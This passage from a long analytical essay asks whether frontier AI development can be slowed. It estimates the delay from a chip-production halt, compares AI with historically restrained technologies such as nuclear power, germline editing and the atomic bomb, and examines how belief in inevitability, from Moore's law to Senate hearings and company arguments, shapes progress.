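A halt to chip production would take effect slowly, because developers would keep all their chips and could install those already on the way. They could also move chips from serving customers to research. If half of their compute already went to research, this could at most double their research compute, which would replace about five months of growth at the fivefold yearly rate. After that, progress would slow much as in the freeze that includes experiments, to 24% of its old pace in the first year and 8% in the third. After three years, the frontier would have made about five months' worth of progress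 and would be roughly 31 months behind.

Much of that delay would probably last after the halt ended, because developers would have no stockpile of new chips to use. Governments would also have only a few suppliers to watch, as Carlsmith notes. But the 31-month estimate assumes that experimental compute limits research. If AI researchers could learn much more from each experiment, progress on existing chips would be faster, and a halt to production alone would not prevent this.

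## Comparing AI with technologies that were slowed or stopped

These estimates of delay assume that somebody imposes a restriction and that it holds. Both sides tend to argue about whether this happens with valuable technologies by listing historical examples. People who believe in momentum cite inventions that spread despite opposition, while their critics cite inventions that governments banned or companies abandoned. Even when these examples are accurate, they can be poor evidence about AI, because each side chose them by how they ended.

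### Choosing cases before looking at how they ended

A fairer comparison starts with the features that should make a technology hard to restrain. The next step is to find cases that resemble AI in those features, and only then to check what happened. Five features cover most arguments from momentum:

- economic value, meaning the money that developers and users expect to make
- military value, meaning how much the technology would strengthen a state against its rivals
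- the number of actors (companies, laboratories or states) that could develop it
- visibility, meaning how easily outsiders can tell that somebody is working on it
- the cost of entry for a newcomer

Restraint should be harder the more valuable a technology is, the more actors can develop it, the easier the work is to hide, and the less it costs to start. Comparisons should use the value people saw in a technology at the time, because one that nobody developed usually looks worthless afterwards.

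Most existing collections don't work this way. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, for example, gathers cases in which somebody could have gained a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. It includes only cases of restraint, so it can prove that restraint is possible but not how common it is. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, has a longer list of about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, and says that many need further study. Nobody has counted how many technologies in history were comparably tempting. If there were 200, 160 cases would mean that people held back 80% of the time. If there were 16,000, the rate would be 1%.

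Even the count of 160 could be too low, because people forget abandoned technologies. Museums and history books cover the weapons that states built and rarely mention those that a committee rejected. Maas argues in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that this makes restraint look rarer than it was. People also tend to assume afterwards that a rejected technology could never have worked. States began or considered 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes, most of which ended without a bomb, and Soviet officials cancelled an early version of the internet. AI is also on the list, because in the early 1990s DARPA ended a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing.

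The list could also be too long, because some of the technologies on it were never very attractive. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it is hard to see what military use it would have had. Nuclear-powered aircraft were dangerous and expensive. One way to exclude such cases is to check whether anyone who was free to use the technology benefited from it. France benefited from nuclear power, so countries that rejected it gave up a benefit. Nuclear-powered aircraft fail this test, because no airline or air force has ever relied on them.

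The technologies in Maas's cases were held back for very different reasons, including treaties, costs and quarrels between officials. For centuries, English investors avoided mechanised sawmills because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. The reason hardly matters for judging momentum, since a technology that a mistaken belief can hold back for centuries does not advance by its own force. It matters much more to anyone who wants to hold back a technology on purpose. Maas finds only a few cases in which people did so because of concern about risk, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure.

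### What simultaneous discovery can show

Simultaneous discovery is the best historical evidence for inevitability, and a simple model shows how far it goes. Suppose *n* teams are independently looking for the same method, and each finds it at a constant rate of *λ* per year. Then:

average wait for the first discovery = 1/(*nλ*)

chance that another team finds it within a year of the first = 1 − *e*^(−(*n* − 1)*λ*)

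With ten teams and a *λ* of 0.1, the average wait is one year. If one team gives up, the wait grows to 1.11 years, a delay of about six weeks. Losing one inventor therefore hardly matters, as the founders of Mechanize say. If the other teams don't hear about the first discovery, there is a 59% chance that at least one of them makes it independently within the following year.

If every team loses half its funding and works at half the rate, the average wait doubles to two years, but there is still a 36% chance of a second discovery within a year of the first. Historians would find many simultaneous discoveries in both cases, even though progress is half as fast in one. If all ten teams lose their funding or their legal permission, nobody makes the discovery. Frequent simultaneous discoveries are mainly a sign that many people are working on a problem, which depends on who funds and permits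 the work.

Lists of simultaneous discoveries also leave out the discoveries that people could have made much earlier. People wove cloth for about five thousand years before the flying shuttle was introduced in 1733. Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) gives the example of penicillin. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould stopped bacteria from growing, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930.

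### Taking money or permission from a whole field

Economists have studied a few cases in which a whole field, rather than a single inventor, lost funding or permission. Clancy's *How to Impede Technological Progress* reviews this research and finds that restrictions usually slow progress, though sometimes only a little.

In August 2001, President George W. Bush barred federal funding for research on new lines of human embryonic stem cells. The economists Furman, Murray and Stern measured how often American scientists cited the main papers in the field. They compared this with a baseline that included citations by foreign scientists and citations of papers on another 1998 breakthrough, which the policy didn't affect. American citations of the stem-cell papers fell from about 80% of the baseline to about 40%, but by 2004 they may have returned to their old level, even though the restriction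 was still in force. Scientists seem to have found private or state money, worked with foreign partners, or set up separate laboratories. A believer in momentum would predict this recovery, but Bush's policy left all those options open.

The American patent office imposed a much stricter restriction during the Second World War. It ordered inventors to keep about one in 25 patent applications secret, under threat of fines and prison, and they could sell those inventions only to the government. Companies that received more of these orders in a field patented less in that field even after the war, when the government had lifted most of them. Some may have given up research in those fields for good.

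Safety rules can also redirect research without slowing it. After a fatal accident in 2008, the University of California greatly increased safety inspections and training in its chemistry laboratories. The laboratories that used the most dangerous substances published about 1.2 fewer papers a year mentioning those substances, but their total output did not fall detectably.

Clancy also finds that restrictions tend to drive out weaker researchers and affect the leaders least. Because the leading companies set the pace in AI, a modest rise in the cost of research might leave fewer companies competing but barely slow progress at the frontier.

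### Nuclear power and supersonic flight

American nuclear power is a valuable technology that regulation slowed. According to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission made its safety rules steadily stricter, sometimes while plants were already under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s, and cost nine times as much. Only two American power reactors begun after 1978 have been finished, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, where their construction started in 2013.

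The United States gave up a lot by not building more nuclear power. AI Impacts estimates that, under better rules, replacing coal with nuclear power for a fifth of American electricity would save about $16 billion a year and prevent about 20,000 early deaths a year from air pollution. France, which made a different political choice after the 1973 oil crisis, gets about 70% of its electricity from reactors.

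Weak demand was part of the cause, though. American electricity use grew by about 7% a year before the oil crisis and less than half as fast afterward. High interest rates made expensive plants harder to finance, and utilities could burn coal or gas instead. A utility without reactors lost little to its rivals, so competition didn't force anyone to keep building them.

The slowdown also reinforced itself. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* explains that reactors had been getting cheaper as companies built more of them. When orders fell, companies had less chance to learn how to build cheaply and safely, and reactors stayed uncompetitive. This is the opposite of the catch-up effect. The restraint has lasted more than four decades but has begun to weaken, partly because of AI. In 2024, Microsoft agreed to buy electricity for its data centres from a reactor at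 Three Mile Island that its owner planned to reopen.

Supersonic passenger flight is much weaker evidence that governments can stop a valuable technology. Congress cancelled funding for an American supersonic airliner in 1971, and two years later the Federal Aviation Administration banned civil supersonic flights over land because of sonic booms. Britain and France still developed Concorde, which carried about 100 passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003. Only their two national airlines bought it, and they flew 14 aircraft in total. Concorde burned so much fuel that most airlines preferred slower, larger jets.

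The ban kept Concorde off some routes, but few passengers could have afforded the fares even without it. Airline passengers now fly more slowly than Concorde's did in 1976, so the long rise in travel speed that Dafoe cites can stall for decades. In June 2025, President Trump ordered the Federal Aviation Administration to lift the ban. If the law was the main obstacle, airlines should start buying supersonic aircraft in the coming years, and if they don't, the obstacle was probably cost.

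### Germline editing and biological weapons

Germline editing means changing the genes of an embryo, sperm or egg so that the resulting person can pass the change on to their descendants. It is cheap by the standards of advanced technology, and many laboratories could attempt it. In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. More than 70 countries prohibit using edited embryos to start a pregnancy. Congress has blocked American trials since 2015 by forbidding the Food and Drug Administration to consider applications for them.

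A loss of permission, supported by a strong norm among scientists, held back embryo editing. Grace notes that countries barely pursue genetic changes to people, even though doing so could make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement to abstain. So far, the restraint has mostly held, which is evidence that a ban can hold even when entry is cheap and many actors are capable. But a country that edits embryos today would wait 20 years for any economic advantage, and parents who want to avoid an inherited disease can usually have doctors test embryos instead, so neither companies nor states lose much by waiting. Even so, American startups began raising money for research on embryo editing in 2025.

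Biological weapons are the clearest case of a state secretly breaking a restraint it had agreed to. President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969, and a treaty banning such weapons took effect in 1975, with no system of inspections. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then expanded its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and only in 1992 did President Boris Yeltsin admit that the military was responsible.

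American restraint on biological weapons lasted, partly because the United States had little use for them. It already had nuclear weapons, and a disease is hard to aim. Competition explains much of the Soviet decision to cheat, since many officials assumed that the Americans were cheating too. A ban on AI research would be similarly easy to break if it covered only work on algorithms, which needs no conspicuous building. Large training runs are harder to hide than a biological weapons plant, which can look like a vaccine factory from outside.

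### The atomic bomb after Germany's defeat

The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, is the best of these cases for the argument from momentum. Many of its scientists joined because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first. By the end of 1944, Allied intelligence had found that Germany was nowhere near building one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat then left the project, the only scientist to do so for reasons of conscience. The project continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945. The Americans tested their first bomb ten weeks after the surrender and dropped two on Japan in August.

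Invested capital and institutions help to explain why work on the Manhattan Project continued after the race with Germany ended. The government had spent about $2 billion and employed more than 100,000 people, and the officials in charge would have struggled to justify stopping so close to finishing the bomb. The ongoing war with Japan also gave them a new reason to continue. A project can therefore continue after the rivalry that justified it ends. An AI company that says it must race because of its competitors might likewise keep going even if those competitors slowed down.

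The US government could have stopped the Manhattan Project. It paid for everything, and the president could have ended the work with one order. He chose not to, and made that choice over weeks rather than years. Other governments later made the opposite choice. Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than could build them.

| Technology | Economic value | Military value | Capable actors | Visibility | Cost of entry | Did restraint last? |
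|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American nuclear power | High | Low | Many utilities, few manufacturers | High | High | Over 40 years, now weakening |
| Supersonic passenger flight | Low | Low | Three or four countries | High | High | No flights since 2003, mainly because of cost |
| Germline editing | Uncertain | Low | Many laboratories | Low until a birth | Low | Mostly |
| Biological weapons | Low | Medium | Many states | Low | Medium | In the United States, but not in the Soviet Union |
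| Atomic bomb in 1945 | Low | High | One country | Low | High | No restraint |

Five cases are too few to calculate a success rate, and the scores are judgements. But the table shows that counting the features that make a technology hard to stop would be a poor way to predict whether it was stopped. Germline editing has many capable actors, work that is easy to hide and low entry costs, yet the restraint has mostly held. Work on the atomic bomb continued even though there was only one capable actor and the cost was very high. In these cases, the losses that decision-makers expected from stopping seem to have mattered more than how easily others could enter the field.

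### Grace's case for restraint and the objections to it

Grace wrote for people who feared that AI could destroy humanity but had dismissed slowing it down. She observes that they rejected the idea because it would require a lot of coordination, even though they had worked for about 15 years on the technical problem of making a superhuman machine safe. She thinks both approaches deserve the same level of ambition. She says the first guess about whether to try slowing some AI research should be "probably", and that people should think hard before ruling it out.

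She also says that people who argue from momentum often mistakenly treat every pressure as unlimited, when in practice pressures are finite. They dismiss a regulation as worthless if it would miss some projects, or a delay if it cannot last forever. Her examples of valuable technologies that people slowed include vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. The Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s.

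Grace quotes the researcher Steven Byrnes, who expected regulation to fail because politicians, voters and businesses all like technology that creates jobs and cures diseases. He also thought that attempting regulation would make AI researchers see safety advocates as enemies. Drug regulation is a good reply to the first argument, since people like cures and still accept long trials. The second argument is weaker now, because in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking for tools to slow frontier AI development.

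A more serious objection is that it is often unclear who could have captured the benefits of going ahead. AI Impacts calls this the biggest reason to doubt that the three cases of restraint it studied show strong resistance to temptation. Spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet might cost $1–10 billion a year and bring benefits of $1–10 trillion, but no company could charge everyone for a cooler climate. Faster trials of covid vaccines would have saved many lives without necessarily earning the manufacturers more. AI companies, by contrast, can charge their customers directly. The objection applies less to nuclear power, since utilities and their customers would have saved the $16 billion a year.

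The cases also differ from AI in how people came to see the danger. Drug regulation became stricter after thalidomide injured thousands of babies, and Italians voted against nuclear power after the Chernobyl disaster. AI has had accidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face, but none on that scale. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, an online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that the obstacle to stopping AI is that people don't understand the threat, not that they can't control technology. If that is right, restraint should become easier as understanding spreads, though people could fully understand the danger and still fear a rival country more.

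Once regulators have the power to refuse permission, they tend to use it. AI Impacts notes that the public blames regulators who approve something harmful but rarely those who block something useful. An agency that could stop training runs might therefore be stricter than politicians expected when they created it. But norms can change faster than laws. For years, climate scientists avoided research on cooling the planet, until the editor of a leading journal broke the taboo. The number of papers then grew more than twentyfold within two years.

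### How AI scores

| Feature | AI in 2026 | Reason | Most similar case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic value | High | Four companies plan over $700 billion of capital spending this year, and developers can charge customers directly | Nuclear power, though AI earns more for its developers |
| Military value | High | The American and Chinese governments treat a lead in AI as a matter of national power | Atomic bomb |
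| Capable actors | Few at the frontier, more behind it | A handful of American companies lead, and Chinese developers follow by several months | Supersonic flight |
| Visibility | Medium | Outsiders can see data centres and count chips, but not what the chips are doing or who is working on algorithms | Between nuclear power and biological weapons |
| Cost of entry | High at the frontier, lower for followers | The largest training runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying a method takes far less | Nuclear power |

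The last three rows are fairly encouraging for anyone who wants to slow frontier AI, because it needs large, expensive sites and chips from very few suppliers, much as nuclear power needs reactors and fuel. The first two rows are discouraging, because AI scores high on both kinds of value and none of the five historical cases scores high on both. Anyone who uses these cases to predict whether restraint on AI will succeed or fail is extrapolating beyond them.

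Maas is pessimistic about three other features that made it easier for governments and companies to abandon a technology: a long programme with no profitable products along the way, control by a single institution, and public dislike. He thought in 2022 that AI had these features weakly or not at all. The first two judgements still hold, since AI companies sell every generation of their models and no single institution controls the field. The third needs revising, because public opposition to data centres has since led several states to consider or impose pauses.

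A technology is also easier to restrict when a law can clearly define what it forbids. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that risks are harder to manage when a technology's capabilities are diffuse and weakly defined. "Dangerous AI" is much harder to define than a power reactor. Legislators could instead forbid training runs above a certain size, but such a cap becomes less effective as algorithms improve.

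Uranium enrichment may be the closest match to AI on both kinds of value, since it produces fuel for power stations and material for bombs. Governments never stopped it, but they made it illegal for private companies to enrich uranium without official oversight, and inspectors check many of the plants. These controls slowed the spread of nuclear weapons to new states much more than they slowed the states that already had them. Similar controls on AI would probably be better at keeping new developers out than at holding back the leaders.

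Carlsmith guesses that if a large coalition of countries controlled compute, it could be reasonably confident for at least a few years that nobody was building AI capable of ending the world. He doubts that this would work for decades, mainly because research on algorithms is hard to monitor. A few years would be short compared with the slowdown in American nuclear power, but much longer than any pause AI companies have tried.

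Slowing AI as much as nuclear power was slowed might not be enough to prevent the catastrophe that some people fear. AI Impacts notes that two nuclear power plants produce about twice as much waste as one, so stopping half of the plants removes about half of the waste problem. But if a single AI system could endanger everyone, stopping half of the developers might only delay the danger. A restriction can therefore show that AI can be slowed and still fail to prevent the catastrophe.

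## Asking whether belief in inevitability affects the outcome

The English investors who avoided mechanised sawmills held back a technology because of a mistaken belief. Beliefs can also push a technology forward. If companies expect rapid progress, they hire, borrow and build to keep up with it, and their spending helps produce the progress they expected. Sociologists call such a forecast a self-fulfilling prophecy.

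Suppose a technology improves by 10% a year even when nobody expects it to improve. Each percentage point of improvement that companies expect adds another 0.6 points, because they invest to keep up:

actual improvement = 10 + 0.6 × expected improvement

If everyone expects 25%, the technology improves by 10 + 15 = 25%, and the forecast is right. But 25% wasn't inevitable, because the technology would have improved by only 10% if nobody had expected any improvement. If everyone expects 40%, they get only 34%. If companies then expect each year's improvement to match the previous year's, the rate gradually falls to 25%. Belief can therefore raise the pace, but only up to a point. We can't tell from an accurate forecast alone how much of the pace came from belief.

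### Moore's law as a timetable

Moore's law is the best-known example. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, noticed from five data points that the most economical number of components on a chip was doubling every year. He forecast 65,000 components by 1975, which Mollick (2006), in a history of the law, judges quite accurate. In 1975 Moore lengthened the doubling time to two years, which also proved about right. Belief in the law can hardly have caused this early progress, since Moore later said he didn't think "anybody was planning their business around it" even in 1975.

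Firms did start to plan around the forecast once it became famous. In 1994 the American chipmakers' association published a national technology roadmap with a 15-year horizon. According to Semiconductor Digest, that edition extended existing trends to 2010, and the roadmap became international in 1999. Schubert (2007), in *Technology Roadmapping in der Halbleiterindustrie*, explains that the international version was presented as the joint work of chipmakers, suppliers and research bodies. Shared dates are useful because a new generation of chips needs machines and materials from many suppliers at once. A supplier has no customers if it is ready two years early and loses the order if it is two years late.

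Moore came to see his law as something that "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress", as quoted in van Gerven's *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*. Slides from JEITA, the Japanese electronics industry association, describe the law as an "unofficial schedule" for introducing new technology.

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, in *Knowing Machines*, found similar planning among supercomputer designers. From the mid-1960s to the early 1980s, they broadly agreed that speed would rise about tenfold every five years. The designer of one machine, the ETA10, decided it had to be ten times as fast as its predecessor. An expert told him to expect chips about four times as fast, so he added enough parallel processors to make up the remaining factor of 2.5. The shared forecast also limited ambition, because a designer who aimed much higher risked failure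 and a price few customers would pay.

For chips, the timetable may have made progress steadier rather than faster. The number of components doubled every year before anyone planned around Moore's law, and about every two years afterwards. But the later pace lasted for almost two decades, while earlier versions of the law had needed revision after a few years. Early improvements may also have been easier, in which case progress would have slowed even more without a timetable. The National Academies' *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004) reports that prices of leading-edge chips fell faster from the mid-1990s, soon after the first roadmap. This fits the idea that planning sped up progress, but there were other causes. Schaller (2001), in *Technological innovation in the semiconductor industry*, treats the roadmap as one element of a broader industrial arrangement, and Mollick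 emphasises foreign competition and the almost unlimited demand for memory chips.

The trend also looked smoother than it was. Moore's 1975 chart showed no chips from 1965 to 1968, because he plotted only chips close to the limit of what manufacturers could make, and he had found none in those years. His partner Robert Noyce reprinted the chart in two widely read articles in 1977 without explaining this. People also came to use the term "Moore's law" for nearly any exponential change in technology, as Moore notes in *Understanding Moore's Law*, and such a loose definition makes the law hard to refute.

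No timetable could remove physical limits. Moore's revised 1975 forecast relied on a new kind of memory chip that the industry expected to sell within a few years. The new chip failed because natural background radiation disturbed it, and chips ended up with fewer components than he had forecast. In the mid-2000s, processor clock speeds stopped rising quickly because faster chips overheated. Even while the doubling continued, it required more and more research. *Looking to the Future* describes the final edition of the international roadmap, which the industry replaced with a more general plan once shrinking transistors was no longer enough. MacKenzie also accepts that many technological predictions fail and that the material world helps determine which ones succeed.

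### Inevitability in the US Senate

Belief in inevitability can also weaken opposition. MacKenzie's example is the accuracy of nuclear missiles. Some people feared that greater accuracy could make a first strike attractive, but they often felt unable to oppose it because they assumed no arms-control agreement could stop it. Their failure to oppose it helped make it possible.

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) looked for this kind of reasoning in American politics. The study covers the six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of recordings. Leach classified the witnesses by affiliation, then grouped passages of one to six lines into themes to find assumptions the speakers shared. Three stood out: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and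 that American companies building it serve the nation's values and interests.

Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, told the senators that the "AI genie is already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said he did not think a proposed pause in AI development would happen, and compared the industry to a gold rush. Two witnesses at that hearing, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed a public letter calling for a six-month pause. Leach concludes that belief in inevitability led participants to dismiss laws that would slow or limit development.

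The quotations are good evidence that some senators reasoned this way, but weaker evidence that they learned to from the industry. Booker spoke at the first hearing and Blumenthal at the second, both before Dally appeared at the third. Sam Altman testified at the first, but Leach infers Altman's belief in inevitability from his testimony and acknowledges that Altman never stated it. The study also has a single author, and it doesn't count how many speakers expressed each view, so it can't show how common this one was.

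Blumenthal's remark was a political forecast. He did not argue that a pause would fail if Congress imposed one. But a senator's forecast about legislation is unusual because his own vote helps decide whether it comes true.

In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev cite research finding that the AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany all present AI as inevitable. They add that it is unclear how such ideas reach policymakers, so nobody can yet estimate how much these ideas affect policy.

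### The pressure to be first

Believing that AI is inevitable does not by itself give a company a reason to hurry. If AI would arrive on the same date whatever the company did, the company might as well save its money. The pressure to hurry comes from also believing that whoever builds AI first will gain a large reward.

Fisher and Severini trace this point to Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist. In a 1993 paper for NASA, he argued that superintelligent machines would offer such an advantage that people would do anything to build them first. Fisher and Severini conclude that if AI as capable as people does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. In the assurance game, for instance, two companies that each expect the other to race will both race, which will seem to confirm what each expected.

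Their argument is plausible, but they do not measure the effect. Companies also build data centres because customers pay for the AI they can already use, and that income would continue even if executives lost interest in superintelligence. To separate the two motives, researchers would need a period in which long-term expectations fell while current sales held up. If spending on frontier research then dropped sharply, belief in superintelligence had probably been sustaining much of it.

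### "If it is coming anyway"

Anthropic cites inevitability to explain why it builds a technology it considers dangerous. *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* (Frazier, 2026) quotes the company's reasoning that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others.

Suppose four companies are trying to build such an AI, and each would take five years on average if it worked alone. By the same formula as for simultaneous discovery, the average wait for the first success is 15 months. If one company withdraws, the wait grows to 20 months, but there is still a 99.8% chance that another will succeed within ten years. Each company can therefore truthfully say that AI is coming without it. But if all four withdrew, none would build it. The reasoning becomes circular when the companies treat AI's arrival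 as independent of their choices, since AI is coming anyway only because the others are acting on the same reasoning.

Even for a single company, the argument ignores timing. In this example, the company's participation brings AI forward by five months, which is harmful if the extra time would have made AI safer.

The reasoning is sound if others would continue anyway and the company improves the outcome by more than it adds to the danger. Suppose a typical developer's AI has a 20% chance of causing a disaster, and a more careful company's has a 10% chance. If the careful company replaces one of four typical developers and has a one in four chance of finishing first, the overall risk falls to 17.5%. But if its presence makes everyone hurry and adds 3 percentage points to each developer's risk, the overall risk is 20.5%, which is higher than the 20% it would have been without the company.

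The evidence is mixed on whether a careful company makes an AI race safer by joining it. OpenAI promised to admit outside evaluators after Anthropic did, so a careful company may improve its rivals' behaviour. But in Armstrong's model of an AI race, adding teams raises the risk. The argument that progress would continue without the company also gets weaker as the company grows, because frontier progress would slow more if a leading developer withdrew than if a small one did.

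A company can build AI because others would build it anyway and, without contradiction, support a law that makes everyone slow down. If it uses the same reasoning to oppose the law, it is making a different claim, that even joint restraint would fail. Frazier quotes Amodei calling the belief that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". In the same essay, Amodei calls the idea of stopping AI untenable. That belief could also be self-fulfilling if enough executives and legislators accept it.

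### Weighing interested testimony

Many people who say AI progress can't be stopped would lose money if it were. Dally's employer sells AI chips, and Amodei's company sells AI models. Forecasters have incentives too. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* (1998) points out that people who claim special knowledge of the future earn lecture fees and book contracts.

But who gains from a claim doesn't settle whether it is true. Some people who think AI is hard to stop also want to stop it. Oldenburg and Papyshev find a deterministic view of technology both in a text by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt, and in a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants faster progress. Self-interest isn't confined to one side either. Andreessen has accused executives who warn about AI of wanting rules that would protect them from new competitors.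 Dismissing everyone with a financial interest would leave few well-informed people to consult.

It is more useful to ask how much more likely a person would be to make the claim if it were true than if it were false. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a chip seller would call AI unstoppable if it were true, and an 80% chance if it were false. A listener who thought the claim 50% likely should raise that only to 53% after hearing the seller make it. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that a campaigner for a halt would admit that AI is very hard to stop if that were true, and a 10% chance if it were false. A listener who again started at 50% should move to 83%. These probabilities are guesses, and the campaigner may have motives too, since urgency helps to raise donations. But writing the guesses down makes it harder to ignore one side's interests and exaggerate the other's.

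A reader can apply this in five steps:

1. Restate the claim so that it specifies who could not stop what, and for how long. Dally's evidence, for example, was that AI algorithms are public and that software can travel anywhere "at the press of a button".
2. Ask what the speaker gains if people believe the claim, and estimate the two probabilities. Do the same for anyone who says AI is easy to stop.
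3. Check the evidence that doesn't depend on the speaker's word, and look for what is missing. Dally was right about algorithms, but his argument did not cover chips, which nobody can send by pressing a button.
4. Compare the claim with the speaker's other statements and actions. Leach notes that industry representatives called AI inevitable but also warned that regulation could hold it back. Both could be true if regulation would only move the work abroad. Still, a company that spends heavily to defeat a limit on AI research probably expects the limit to have some effect.
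5. Count independent sources rather than speakers. Noyce's articles added no new data to Moore's chart. Fisher and Severini make a similar point about surveys in which experts predicted when AI would match people. In one, only 31% of those invited replied, and about 68% of respondents came from conferences that the survey's own creators had run.
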